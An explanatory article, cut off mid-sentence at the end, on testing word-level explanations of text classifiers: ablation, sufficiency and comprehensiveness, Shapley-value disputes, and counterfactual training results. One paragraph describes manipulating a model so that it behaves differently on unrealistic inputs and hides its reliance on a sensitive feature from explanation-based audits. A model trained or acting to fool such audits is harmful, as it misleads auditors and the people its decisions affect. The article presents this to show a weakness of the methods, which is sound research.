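# Counterfactually trained text classifiers and what they show about feature explanations

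## What are counterfactual training, feature explanations and out-of-distribution inputs?

A text classifier is a program that assigns one of a fixed set of labels to a text, such as "positive" or "negative" to a film review. Counterfactual training means training a classifier on both the original texts and altered copies of them. Some researchers make the copies by removing words at random. Others have people change a text as little as possible until a different label fits it. Researchers have used both kinds of classifier to test feature explanations, which are scores or selections of input words meant to show what a prediction depended on. The founding experiments date from 2019 to 2021. Most used BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, or models of about the same size, which are tiny by current standards.

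Many feature explanations rely on removing a word from the input and measuring how the classifier's output changes. A review with missing words is an out-of-distribution input for an ordinary classifier, because it resembles nothing in the training data. The change in output may therefore partly reflect the gaps in the text, not just the importance of the missing words.

### Classifiers and feature explanations

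A neural classifier $f$ takes an input text $x$ and outputs a probability for each label. The prediction $\hat{y}$ is the label with the highest probability, and the classifier's confidence is that probability, $f(x)_{\hat{y}}$. A reader can't tell from an output such as "positive, 0.90" which words produced the 0.90.

A feature explanation tries to fill that gap for one prediction at a time. According to Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, the most common form assigns a numerical score to every token, meaning a word or a piece of one. Other methods score pairs of words or phrases, which suits tasks like fact-checking, where a name in the claim has to match the same name in the evidence. Researchers turn scores into a selection by keeping the few highest-scoring words. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability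 and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, write this selection as a row of zeros and ones, with a 1 for each word kept.

For example, a classifier might predict "positive" for the invented review "The plot wanders but the acting is superb." An explanation of that prediction might give "superb" a score of 0.6, "acting" 0.1, "wanders" −0.2 and the other words roughly zero. Several methods can produce such scores.

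Attention weights are numbers the network computes to set how much each position in the text contributes to the next step. To use them as an explanation, one reads off the heavily weighted words. In *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven datasets in which people marked the evidence for each label, DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019) note that this can mislead, probably because earlier processing has mixed information from neighbouring words into each position before the network weights it.

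Gradients measure how steeply the predicted probability rises or falls when the vector of numbers representing a word changes slightly. Integrated Gradients adds up these gradients along a path from an uninformative baseline, such as all zeros or a row of MASK tokens, to the real text.

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) doesn't need access to the network's internals. It removes many different subsets of words from a text, records the classifier's probability for each altered copy, and fits a linear model to the results. Each word's score is its coefficient in that model. Sun's 2026 outline still lists all of these families of methods and cites recent work that adapts them to language models that generate text, so the methods are less dated than the classifiers in the early experiments.

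There are several ways to "remove" a word from a text, and Hase and colleagues call the rule for doing so a Replace function. One can delete the word, which shortens the text, replace it with a MASK token, set its vector to zero, or hide it from attention so that no other position draws on it. These four rules produce an ablated input, a text in which some words are missing or blank. A fifth rule, the most laborious, fills the gaps with substitute words from a language model and averages the classifier's predictions over them.

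### Sufficiency and comprehensiveness

How would anyone know whether "superb" was the right word to pick? DeYoung and colleagues proposed two measures, building on earlier work, and both compare the classifier's confidence before and after words disappear:

$$\text{sufficiency} = f(x)_{\hat{y}} - f(x_{\text{only selected}})_{\hat{y}}$$

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = f(x)_{\hat{y}} - f(x_{\text{without selected}})_{\hat{y}}$$

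The label $\hat{y}$ is always the one that the classifier predicted for the complete text. Suppose the classifier gives "positive" a probability of 0.90 for the review above. Keeping only "superb" gives 0.85, so sufficiency is 0.90 − 0.85 = 0.05. Removing only "superb" gives 0.30, so comprehensiveness is 0.90 − 0.30 = 0.60. A good explanation has low sufficiency and high comprehensiveness. The name "sufficiency" is misleading, since a high score means that the selected words were *not* sufficient.

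An explanation can score well on one measure and badly on the other. If the review had also called the film "wonderful", "superb" alone might still hold the confidence at 0.85, but removing "superb" might only lower the confidence to 0.86, because "wonderful" would still be there. The explanation would then score well on sufficiency but badly on comprehensiveness (0.04), because it would have found enough evidence for the prediction but not all of it.

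Either score can be negative. Sufficiency is negative when the classifier is more confident on the fragment than on the whole text. Comprehensiveness is negative when removing the supposedly important words makes the classifier more confident, which DeYoung and colleagues call counterintuitive if those words were the reason for the prediction.

Both measures require choosing how many words to select. DeYoung and colleagues first suggest using the average number that people marked as evidence in each dataset. They also define a version that averages over selecting the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words. Hase and colleagues average over keeping 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of the words for sufficiency, and over removing the same shares for comprehensiveness.

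Papers often multiply the scores by 100 and call the units points, so 0.60 becomes 60. Converting the units does not make scores from different papers comparable. SNLI, for example, is a collection of sentence pairs labelled by whether one sentence follows from the other, contradicts it or does neither. On SNLI data, DeYoung and colleagues report a comprehensiveness of 0.437 for LIME. Hase and colleagues report 82.18 points, nearly twice as much, for LIME with a Standard model, meaning a classifier trained only on complete, unedited texts. The two experiments used different classifiers, Replace functions and cut-offs. SNLI inputs in the benchmark average 16 tokens, of which 1% is less than a word, so the cut-offs alone probably explain some of the gap. Because a sufficiency or comprehensiveness score depends on the explanation, the classifier and the removal rule, it is safest to compare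 scores only within one experiment.

### Two meanings of counterfactual training

Hase and colleagues train a classifier on complete texts and on copies that have words removed at random but keep the original label. They call this procedure Counterfactual Training, and it produces a Counterfactual-Trained (CT) model.

A separate line of work starts with *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data* (Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton, 2019). Kaushik et al. paid crowd workers to revise texts so that a different label applied, without making unnecessary changes. The originals and revisions together are called counterfactually augmented data (CAD), and a classifier trained on both is a CAD-trained model. Programs can also make the edits, by swapping keywords or rewriting whole sentences.

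One line from a film review, with a revision that Kaushik and colleagues collected and an invented ablated copy, shows how little the two procedures have in common:

| Version | Text | Label in training |
|---|---|---|
| Original | one of the worst ever scenes in a sports movie. 3 stars out of 10. | negative |
| Ablated copy | one ____ the ____ ever ____ ____ a ____ movie. ____ stars ____ ____ 10. | negative |
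| Label-flipping edit | one of the wildest ever scenes in a sports movie. 8 stars out of 10. | positive |

In the ablated copy, random deletion removed "worst" and "3", the only evidence for the label, but the label is still "negative". Training on many such copies gives the classifier practice at predicting from incomplete text. The edited version has no gaps, but two of its words are changed and its label is flipped. "Sports movie" now occurs once under each label, so it cannot help predict the label within this pair.

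Both procedures are counterfactual, but they address different what-if questions. Removing a word is meant to show what the classifier would have output without it, while editing a review is meant to show how it would have read if its author had liked the film and everything else had stayed the same. In *Counterfactual Training*, Altmeyer, Buszydlik and colleagues (2026) use the term in a third way. As the model trains, they generate counterfactual explanations from it, which are small changes to an input that would change the model's decision, such as changes to a loan application that would turn a refusal into an approval. They train the model so that these explanations become realistic and feasible.

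### Two kinds of out-of-distribution input

An out-of-distribution input is one that does not come from the distribution behind the classifier's training data. When a model is first trained on general text and then fine-tuned on a specific task, Hase and colleagues use the fine-tuning data to decide what counts as out-of-distribution. BERT's general training consisted largely of predicting the words behind MASK tokens, but a BERT sentiment classifier fine-tuned on complete reviews never has to predict sentiment from text with MASK tokens, so such text is out-of-distribution for it.

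Ablated inputs are out-of-distribution for a Standard model because an experimenter has removed words from them. People rarely write reviews with half their words missing, so the classifier may never receive one outside a test of explanations.

Out-of-domain texts are natural texts from another source, such as a product review given to a classifier trained on film reviews. Classifiers usually have trouble with them because something that predicted the label in the training data no longer does. *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (Feder, Keith and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a classifier that identifies diagnoses of a medical condition from patient records. The training records come from several hospitals, which differ in how often they see the condition and in the boilerplate they use. The boilerplate therefore predicts the diagnosis, and the classifier relies partly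 on formatting markers. Its accuracy drops on records from a hospital outside the training set.

The formatting is a spurious feature because it predicts the label in the training data but may not do so elsewhere. Kaushik and colleagues suggest asking whether changing such a feature would change the correct label. Changing the layout of a medical record doesn't change the patient's condition. A feature can still be relevant to the label even if it doesn't carry over perfectly to other data. Feder and colleagues point out that "boring" may count more heavily against a book than against a kitchen appliance, but it bears directly on the verdict in both cases.

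Each form of counterfactual training may not help with the problem the other addresses. Ablated copies expose a classifier to gaps in the text, but they all come from the original data source. Label-flipping edits come from that source too, and they contain no gaps. Kaushik and colleagues hoped that these edits would indirectly produce classifiers that hold up better in new domains, by breaking up spurious associations. Experiments are needed to determine whether either kind of training carries over to the other kind of input.

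### Faithful and plausible explanations

An explanation is faithful if it matches what the model relied on, and plausible if it matches what people regard as the evidence. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) complain that researchers often confuse the two, although an explanation can easily have one property without the other.

*A Survey of Explainable AI and Proposal for a Discipline of Explanation* (2023) describes a classifier that sorts messages from a newsgroup collection into "atheism" and "Christianity" with 92.4% accuracy on the test set. For one message it gives atheism a probability of 0.58, and LIME attributes 0.15 of that to the word "Posting". By that estimate, the probability without the word would be 0.43, and the prediction would flip. If deleting "Posting" really does lower the probability by 0.15, the explanation is faithful and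 the fault lies with the classifier, even though the explanation looks wrong to a person because "Posting" has nothing to do with God. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), who introduced LIME in *Why Should I Trust You?*, warn that headers and author names in this collection reveal the label, and that accuracy on it considerably overstates how well a classifier would perform in real use.

An odd-looking explanation can come from a fault in the classifier or in the explanation method, and it takes a test to tell which. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) reports on a newsgroup classifier with 92% accuracy, for which the explanation method LIME picked sensible words such as "crypto" in one document and uninformative ones in the next. The words alone don't show whether the classifier or LIME went wrong in the second document.

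Researchers usually measure plausibility by comparing an explanation with a rationale, the words that people highlighted or edited as evidence for a label. On the film reviews in the benchmark of DeYoung and colleagues, attention weights matched the human highlights better than LIME did (0.417 against 0.280, where 1 is perfect agreement and random scores got 0.259). But LIME scored higher on comprehensiveness (0.187 against 0.129), so the words it picked mattered more to the classifier's confidence, at least by this measure.

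Jacovi and Goldberg worry about what happens when people trust an explanation because it looks convincing. They imagine a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing but unfaithful explanation, and mistakes that explanation for the model's actual reasoning. In *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), they go further and call the pursuit of plausibility in AI explanations an ethical issue.

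They also argue that asking people to rate explanations cannot measure faithfulness, since anyone who already knew what the model relied on would not need the explanation. They do not expect any method to be perfectly faithful, and would rather ask how faithful it is, for which models and on which inputs. Evidence of faithfulness therefore has to come from the classifier's behaviour, and researchers have mostly looked for it by erasing words and observing the output. In 2026, Sun still describes sufficiency and comprehensiveness as the common tests, but cautions that erasing words may itself shift the input distribution.

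## Why can removing words give a misleading explanation?

Removing part of an input can lower a classifier's accuracy even if the missing part was unimportant. Researchers commonly tested explanations of image classifiers by blanking out the pixels ranked most important and measuring how far accuracy fell. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) argues that the altered images come from a different distribution than the training images, so the fall alone cannot show that the pixels were informative.

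They measured how large the confusion could be with ResNet-50, a widely used image network, and ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. On intact images the network was right 76.68% of the time. After they replaced a random 90% of the pixels with an average colour, accuracy dropped to 0.5%. They then trained new networks on images with the same kind of damage, and these reached 63.53%. The remaining tenth of the pixels therefore held enough information for most of the original accuracy, and only about 13 of the 76 points lost look like the price of missing information. (The split isn't exact, since the new networks may use pixels that the old one ignored.)

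A second experiment used artificial data with 16 features, only four of which helped predict the label. Hooker and colleagues ranked the useless features first and removed features from a linear model in that order. Accuracy fell quickly, as it would with a good ranking. But when they retrained the model after each removal, accuracy held until they had removed all 12 useless features.

The formula behind the data complicates this apparent demonstration that removal can reward a terrible explanation. All 16 features shared a common source of noise. A linear model can use the 12 signal-free features to subtract that noise from the other four, and the best-fitting one does. So although the ranking was the worst possible description of the data, the original model did depend on those 12 features, and removing them harmed its predictions.

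Hase and colleagues argue that if a trained classifier's confidence falls when an experimenter replaces some words, the replacement unambiguously caused the fall. The classifier might have answered differently if such inputs had been familiar, but it would then have had different training data and been a different model. The researchers agree that out-of-distribution inputs are a problem for explanations, but think this claim needs a stronger argument.

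### The argument from social misalignment

Their own argument can be set out in four steps:

1. People expect a feature explanation to reflect how the classifier has learned to treat words as evidence for or against a label.
2. On inputs unlike any in its training data, a classifier has had nothing to learn from. Its predictions there depend heavily on its initial weights, the random seed (which fixes things like the order of the training examples) and hyperparameters, the settings a developer chooses before training.
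3. Explanations that remove words, and scores such as sufficiency and comprehensiveness, rely on predictions for inputs of this kind.
4. These explanations and scores therefore partly reflect accidents of training, which is not what people take them to reflect.

Hase and colleagues call this mismatch social misalignment. They take the idea from *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, where Jacovi and Goldberg applied it to a different kind of system. In a "select-predict" model, one network selects some of the words and a second network predicts the label from those words alone. A reader assumes that the meaning of the selected words drove the prediction. But the first network could determine the label itself and encode it in the positions of the words it selects. Jacovi and Goldberg tested this by training a separate classifier on the pattern of selected positions,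 without the words. For one such system, it recovered the decision on film-review sentences 62.8% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. They concede that this doesn't prove the second network used the encoded label. If it did, the selected words would still be the only words it received, so the explanation would be faithful in the usual technical sense but useless to the reader.

Hase and colleagues' claim about what people expect is a suggestion, not a survey result. By "people" they mean a typical person who has heard the standard description, that these explanations identify the words "important" to a decision. They acknowledge that different groups may interpret explanations differently.

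The claim about accidents of training has indirect support. Hase and colleagues cite evidence that seeds and hyperparameters affect neural models even on familiar inputs, and infer that they also affect them on unfamiliar inputs, where no training data offset the influence. But if seeds matter on all inputs, every explanation of a neural classifier is misaligned to some degree. Hase and colleagues accept this, writing that explanations are misaligned "to the extent that" unexpected factors influence them. They leave the question of how much these factors matter to later work.

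Whether ablated inputs are unfamiliar also seems to depend on the model. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024), in *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, extended the argument to autoregressive language models, which generate text one token at a time. They either masked or deleted tokens in film-review sentences, and counted an altered sentence as out-of-distribution if the model gave it a lower probability than 99% of the intact sentences. For an off-the-shelf, instruction-tuned version of Gemma-2b, a small Google model, between 93% and 99% of the masked sentences were out-of-distribution, depending on which explanation method chose the tokens. With deletion, the range was 20% to 81%. For a version fine-tuned on the task, the figure was at most 2.3% with either masking or deletion.

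That last figure counts against the assumption that ablated text is always unfamiliar to a classifier. But it doesn't refute Hase and colleagues, who define out-of-distribution by where an input comes from, not by the probability a model gives it. A model can give a sentence with missing words an ordinary probability without having learned from any example which label suits such a sentence.

### A classifier trained on single words

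Hase and colleagues illustrate the problem with an extreme case. Suppose someone fine-tunes BERT to judge the sentiment of individual words, using a sentiment dictionary, and then explains its predictions by replacing words with the MASK token. Every input is one word long, so every removal produces the same ablated input, a lone MASK. The importance of any word $x$ is then

$$f(x)_{\hat{y}} - f(\text{MASK})_{\hat{y}}$$

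MASK is not in the dictionary, so no training example paired it with a label. Fine-tuning changes the weights that process MASK, and the dictionary may indirectly influence the model's output for MASK, but nothing pushes that output towards a right answer.

Suppose two training runs differ only in their random seed and give identical predictions for every word in the dictionary. Their predictions differ only for MASK, where run A gives a 0.50 probability of "positive" and run B gives 0.90.

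| Word | Confidence in predicted label (both runs) | Importance in run A | Importance in run B |
|---|---|---|---|
| superb | 0.95 (positive) | 0.95 − 0.50 = 0.45 | 0.95 − 0.90 = 0.05 |
| awful | 0.95 (negative) | 0.95 − 0.50 = 0.45 | 0.95 − 0.10 = 0.85 |

The two words look equally important in run A, but "awful" looks 17 times as important as "superb" in run B, although the two classifiers have learned exactly the same thing about both words.

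The explanation still ranks words correctly within one label. If "good" gets a confidence of 0.80, it scores 0.15 less than "superb" in both runs, because the same unlearned number is subtracted from both words' confidences within each run. Only the sizes of the scores and the comparisons between labels go wrong. In longer texts, the ranking can also change, because removing different words leaves different fragments, each with its own unlearned component, and the errors may not cancel.

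### Why an explanation might include odd behaviour

One could accept all of this and still object that the explanation isn't misleading. Run B does output 0.90 for a lone MASK, and an explanation that left this out would make the classifier look simpler than it is. The reply to Hooker and colleagues also supports this objection, because if there is no ambiguity about why a fixed classifier's confidence fell, the fall is a true measurement of that classifier.

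The objection has a worked-out basis in a dispute over Shapley values, which come from game theory. A Shapley value credits each feature with its average contribution to the output over all the orders in which one could add the features. The calculation needs a number $v(S)$ for the output when only the features in a set $S$ are known, and there are two main ways to define it:

$$v_{\text{int}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\left[f(x_S, X_{\bar{S}})\right] \qquad v_{\text{obs}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\left[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S\right]$$

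The interventional version, $v_{\text{int}}$, keeps the known features and fills in the others with values from the whole dataset, even if the combination makes no sense. The observational version, $v_{\text{obs}}$, fills them in only with values that tend to occur with the known ones. Replacing words with MASK resembles the interventional version, but with one fixed filler instead of many. Asking a language model to suggest substitutes that fit the context is closer to the observational version.

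*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) defends intervention. It argues that an algorithm's inputs cause its output, whatever the causal relations between the things they describe, so the way to find a feature's effect is to set that feature and leave the others unchanged. Its example has two features that are each 0 or 1 with equal probability and always equal to each other. The model is $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1$, so it ignores $x_2$. For the input (1, 1), the output is 0.5 above average. The interventional version gives all 0.5 to $x_1$. The observational version gives 0.25 to each feature, because knowing $x_2$ reveals $x_1$. It credits a feature that the model never uses because it leaves out the input (0, 1), which never occurs in the data.

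If a language model replaced the last word of the invented review "The plot wanders but the acting is superb", it would probably choose other praise, because "but" sets up a contrast. The classifier would stay confident, so "superb" would appear to matter little even if the classifier relied on that word alone.

Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020) take the opposite side in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (the "data manifold" is roughly the set of inputs that could realistically occur). They argue that a model isn't trained on unrealistic inputs and may behave wildly on them, so explanations that rely on them are garbage. They generated data in which unusual points stood out because five of their 20 features broke a pattern. A detector identified these points perfectly, and a correct explanation would rank those five features highest. Interventional Shapley values failed to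 rank them highest about a quarter of the time with minimal noise and two thirds of the time at the highest noise level, while observational values did far better. The interventional method had created unusual points of its own by mixing features from different points, so its explanations partly reflected those artificial points.

Their other experiment is harder to judge. They trained a network on census data to predict whether someone earned over $50,000, then adjusted it with a penalty for depending on the person's sex. The adjusted network made the same predictions as the original on 98.5% of the data. Its interventional Shapley value for sex was zero, whereas the observational values were similar for both networks. Frye and colleagues think the zero hides bias, because networks with nearly identical predictions are nearly identically biased. By Janzing and colleagues' reasoning, zero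 would be the right answer to the narrower question of whether changing only the entry for sex changes the output.

Deliberate deception is a stronger reason to distrust unnatural inputs. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) describes how researchers manipulated models that relied solely on a sensitive feature, such as racial background, for realistic inputs. They changed the models' behaviour only on unrealistic inputs, which reduced the feature's interventional Shapley value to zero. A vendor could in principle do the same with a text classifier by training it to ignore sensitive features whenever MASK tokens appear.

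### Which purposes favour which side

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that the right version depends on whether someone wants to understand a particular model or the world that the data describe.

A rejected loan applicant wants to know which features affected the bank's model's prediction. Chen and colleagues trained a model to predict loan defaults, ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value, and set them to their averages one by one. The predicted risk fell much faster when they ranked features by interventional Shapley value. Their design nearly guaranteed this result, because in a linear model a feature's interventional value is exactly the change in output from setting that feature to its average. Still, the experiment illustrates that attributing a prediction to features the model doesn't use does not help the applicant.

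A biologist looking for the genes behind a drug response cares little about any particular model. Chen and colleagues took real gene measurements from leukaemia patients and simulated a response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. They fitted a model that tends to use only one gene from a correlated group. Observational values recovered more of the 40 than interventional values did, because they also gave credit to the correlated genes the model left out. Interventional values recovered more when Chen and colleagues instead fitted a model that itself spreads weight over correlated genes. Fitting that model took seconds, while preparing the observational calculation took six hours.

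For text classifiers, being true to the model seems the better default, since most people who ask for an explanation want to know about the classifier. Chen and colleagues make the same point about explainable AI generally. Someone whose classifier will receive redacted documents or badly scanned pages has a further reason to care how it responds to missing text, even when that response is an accident of training. A developer who wants to know what a classifier learned about "superb" from ordinary reviews does not have that reason. An auditor has to worry about both proxies and tampering.

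The dispute was still open in 2026. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) conclude that no method is free of assumptions and ask researchers to report their assumptions along with the scores. They note that the two versions agree only when features are independent, which words in a sentence never are. *ExplainerPFN* (2026) describes a method that estimates feature importance from data and predictions without access to the model. Its estimates can therefore only be true to the data.

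Rawal, Delaney and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* that explanations of tabular-data models should differ when the models work differently inside, but should stay the same when only the behaviour on unrealistic inputs changes. They propose scoring an explanation by how well its top features predict the model's outputs on real data, and they report that this catches the kind of tampering described above every time. This score would not settle Janzing and colleagues' example, however, because $x_2$ predicts that model's output just as well as $x_1$ does.

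Hase and colleagues avoid choosing between the model and the data by changing the classifier, much as Chen and colleagues did with the genes. If training includes texts with words removed, the classifier learns from data how to respond to a gap, and an explanation can reflect that response without surprising anyone. They don't claim that this removes every effect of the random seed. It also only helps someone who can still decide how to train the classifier. Retraining a Standard model that is already in use produces a different model, and explaining the new model doesn't explain the original.

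## How is a classifier trained to expect missing words, and what does that change?

Counterfactual Training adds one step to ordinary training. For every batch of labelled texts, Hase and colleagues make a second copy of each text with most of its words removed:

```
for each batch of labelled texts:
    copies = empty list
    for each text x with label y in the batch:
        s  = random choice from 5%, 10%, 20%, 50%
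        e  = random selection of a share s of the words in x
        x' = Replace(x, e)         (removes every word not in e)
        add (x', y) to copies      (the label stays the same)
    update the classifier on the batch and the copies together
```

Each copy of a 20-word review keeps 1, 2, 4 or 10 of its words, and the average copy loses almost four fifths of the text. When an input has a question and a document, Hase and colleagues remove words only from the document, because the question determines what counts as evidence.

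Drawing the share first matters because tossing a coin for each word of a long text nearly always leaves about half the words. For texts of 1,024 tokens, Vafa, Deng and colleagues (2021) calculated in *Rationales for Sequential Predictions* that between 464 and 560 tokens would remain in 99% of cases, and that the chance of fewer than ten remaining is below $10^{-284}$. A classifier trained with coin tosses would therefore never receive the short fragments that explanations tend to keep.

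Hase and colleagues compute sufficiency at these same four shares. They compute comprehensiveness on texts that keep between 50% and 95% of their words, and the training copies match only the 50% case. A text missing one word in twenty is presumably less unusual for a classifier trained on both complete and half-empty texts, but the training doesn't cover that case directly.

### Why the label stays the same

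The ablated sports-film review in the first section kept its "negative" label after losing "worst" and "3", which looks like training on a wrong label. Hase and colleagues reply in their *Supplement to “The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods”* that an ideal classifier would predict from the remaining evidence and allow for the possibility that the missing words supported the opposite label.

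The usual training loss rewards this behaviour. It penalises a classifier by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct label. Suppose a fragment such as "____ a ____ movie" comes from a positive review 60% of the time. If the classifier gives "positive" a probability of $q$ whenever it receives this fragment, its average penalty is

$$-0.6 \ln q - 0.4 \ln (1-q)$$

The penalty is 0.98 for $q = 0.9$ and reaches its minimum of 0.67 at $q = 0.6$. So training on the labels of many copies leads the classifier to assign the right probability, even if the fragment doesn't contain enough information to determine the label of any single copy. In general, the loss is lowest when $f(x_S)_y = P(y \mid x_S)$, the true frequency of label $y$ among texts that contain the remaining words $x_S$.

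The argument holds only if words are removed at random. If a program removed more words from negative reviews than from positive ones, a classifier could predict the label from the gaps alone, much as the predictor in a select-predict model could from the positions of the selected words.

Vafa and colleagues tested the idea on an artificial language for which they knew the right answers. Each text has 17 random binary digits, an equals sign, and then whichever digit occurred more often. A model given only a single 1 should assign "1" a probability of about 0.60 as the final answer. They trained one small network on complete texts and another on texts with random tokens hidden. The two did equally well on complete texts, but only the second made suitably uncertain predictions for incomplete ones. Real language is harder, since a classifier receives most fragments only once and has to generalise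 from similar ones.

This affects the dispute over Shapley values. If a classifier's probabilities are accurate, $P(y \mid x_S)$ equals the observational value $v_{\text{obs}}(S)$, the average output over complete texts that contain the remaining words. An ideal CT model would therefore give observational answers even when an experimenter removes words by a crude rule. In the review from the first section, "superb" would get less credit, just as it does when a language model fills the gap. Someone who wants to know only how the classifier treats complete reviews could call that a distortion, but it would come from the training data rather than from a random seed.

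### Why the removals are random

Ideally, the copies would lack the words that explanation methods actually remove. Hase and colleagues give two reasons for not training on such copies. First, generating explanations during training could multiply the number of forward passes (runs of the network on an input) by up to 1,000, because explaining a single prediction can take hundreds or thousands of passes. Second, each update to the classifier may change which words the explanations select.

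Hase and colleagues did try training on real explanations to a limited extent, for example by using them only in the last round. The trials still took a lot of computation, and the researchers had to settle on one particular version of the model, which might not be the most accurate. The resulting sufficiency and comprehensiveness scores were sometimes similar to those of Standard models, from which Hase and colleagues infer that these classifiers coped less well with missing words than CT models did. The supplement gives no figures for these trials, so readers can learn little from them about what a longer version, or one that needed less computation, might achieve.

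Copies with words missing at random therefore only approximate the inputs that explanation methods test. A method that searches for the best-scoring words may find the rare fragments on which the classifier's training helps least.

### Five ways to remove a word

The attention mask is the Replace function that Hase and colleagues introduced. It sets the attention weight of each removed word to zero and rescales the rest so that they sum to 1. If three words have weights 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, removing the first changes the weights to 0, 0.6 and 0.4. The remaining words keep their original position numbers, so the network still has some indication of where the gap is.

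Replacing a word with the MASK token or a zero vector keeps the word's place, while deleting it moves all later words up. BERT's general training includes the MASK token, but a vector of zeros corresponds to no token in the vocabulary.

Marginalising is the only one of the five that produces texts without gaps. If $\tilde{x}$ stands for a text that the language model has filled in, the prediction is

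$$\arg\max_y \sum_{\tilde{x}} p(\tilde{x} \mid x_S)\, f(\tilde{x})_y$$

Hase and colleagues sample ten possible fillings because there are far too many to add up. They also tried 25, 50 and 100 on part of SNLI and were surprised to find that ten worked best, by a small margin. Even with ten samples, the method was more than ten times slower than the others.

### How well classifiers cope with each kind of removal

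To compare the five functions, Hase and colleagues trained BERT and RoBERTa, a retrained version of BERT, on SNLI and on SST-2, a set of short film-review extracts labelled positive or negative. They trained ten models with different random seeds for each combination, using 10,000 training examples per dataset. They then removed a random 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens and measured accuracy. Since every function removed the same share of tokens at random, they attribute differences in accuracy to how unfamiliar each function makes the text.

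For Standard models, the attention mask and the MASK token worked best. The better of the two beat the third-best function by up to 1.61 points for BERT on SNLI, 2.42 for BERT on SST-2, 4.72 for RoBERTa on SST-2 and 5.48 for RoBERTa on SNLI. With BERT on SST-2, the zero vector trailed the MASK token by up to 10.45 points. Marginalising was regularly more than 10 points behind the best function, which is odd, since it should produce the most natural-looking texts.

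Part of that last gap may come from the experiment's design. For the other four functions, Hase and colleagues removed ten different random sets of words from each text and took the majority vote of the ten predictions. For marginalising, they used only one set, to save time. The vote is a big advantage because even with 80% of the tokens removed each time, the ten random fragments together contain about 89% of the text on average. A language model's guesses can also mislead the classifier, for example by filling "the acting is ____" with "terrible". The experiment doesn't separate these effects, so it is weak evidence that marginalising makes inputs less familiar.

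Hase and colleagues then trained models with Counterfactual Training (CT), but only for BERT on SNLI and with four of the functions, because marginalising was too slow to use in training. They again used ten seeds for each. CT raised accuracy on ablated inputs by up to 22.9 points. The differences between functions almost disappeared, except that the attention mask and the zero vector differed by 2.23 points when 80% of tokens were missing.

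The size of this gain shows that, in the worst case, at least 22.9 points of a Standard model's errors on ablated text aren't due to missing information, because a network of the same design could classify those cases correctly from the same fragments. The vote applies here too, so the gain on a single fragment may differ. More training time doesn't explain the gain, since the CT models went through the data 10 times and the Standard models 20 times, which evens out the number of texts processed.

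Hase and colleagues recommend using the attention mask or the MASK token with a Standard model. With Counterfactual Training, deletion is also acceptable. The 22.9-point gain may not be typical, and it may not hold for RoBERTa or for sentiment, where they did not run this comparison.

### What it costs on complete texts

A classifier that spends half its training on fragments might get worse at reading whole texts. For a second set of BERT models, trained with the attention mask on six datasets, the supplement reports these accuracies on complete texts:

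| Dataset | Task | Standard (%) | CT (%) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | relation between two sentences | 85.84 | 85.08 | −0.76 |
| BoolQ | yes/no questions about a passage | 74.16 | 73.76 | −0.40 |
| FEVER | fact-checking | 89.66 | 89.72 | +0.06 |
| Evidence Inference | findings of medical trials | 58.81 | 57.35 | −1.46 |
| SST-2 | sentiment | 92.89 | 92.43 | −0.46 |
| MultiRC | reading comprehension | 68.96 | 67.76 | −1.20 |

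The average loss is about 0.7 points, which the supplement describes as small but consistent. "Consistent" is a little strong, because the 95% confidence intervals overlap on every dataset, and for Evidence Inference they extend about 3 points either way. Each figure also comes from only one model per dataset, chosen from ten seeds by its performance on validation data. The drops on five of six datasets suggest a real loss, but at least five drops would occur by chance about one time in nine if gains and drops were equally likely.

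Vafa and colleagues found no drawback. They work with models that predict the next word, and look for the smallest set of earlier words from which a model would still make the same prediction. This requires a model that responds sensibly to incomplete text, which ordinary models don't always do. For example, when GPT-2, a language model from 2019, was given only the word "the" at any position except the start of the text, its top prediction for the next word was another "the".

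Vafa and colleagues hide random words from attention during training. Hase and colleagues, who arrived at the method independently, describe it as equivalent to Counterfactual Training with the attention mask. Vafa and colleagues train on complete texts half the time. For the other half, when fine-tuning GPT-2, they pick a random number of tokens, from one to the whole text, and keep that many, chosen at random. After 15 hours on a single graphics processor, a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters no longer repeated "the". Its perplexity on new complete texts, a measure of how badly a model predicts them, fell from 18.3 to 17.1. They attribute this improvement to the test texts, which were more like the fine-tuning data than like GPT-2's original training data. A translation model scored 34.8 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations, both before and after.

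### Accuracy as a stand-in for familiarity

Hase and colleagues use accuracy as a proxy for how unfamiliar an ablated input is. The proxy is reasonable when the same words are missing, but the functions don't all leave the same information. Deletion, unlike MASK tokens, hides where words were removed. A classifier could therefore do worse after deletion because it has lost useful clues about word order, even if text with words deleted were perfectly familiar to it. Accuracy also doesn't measure confidence. If a classifier's probability for the right label falls from 0.95 to 0.55, its accuracy is unchanged, but its sufficiency score rises by 0.40.

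*Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) provides more direct evidence by statistically testing whether an input is in-distribution for RoBERTa. Masked texts passed consistently only when fine-tuning had included masked texts. An importance measure chose which words to mask in this test, so the result holds for the kind of removal that explanations make, not just for random masking.

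Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, measure whether removal pushes predictions towards one label. If $p_y$ is the share of complete inputs for which the classifier predicts label $y$, and $q_y$ is the share of ablated inputs, then

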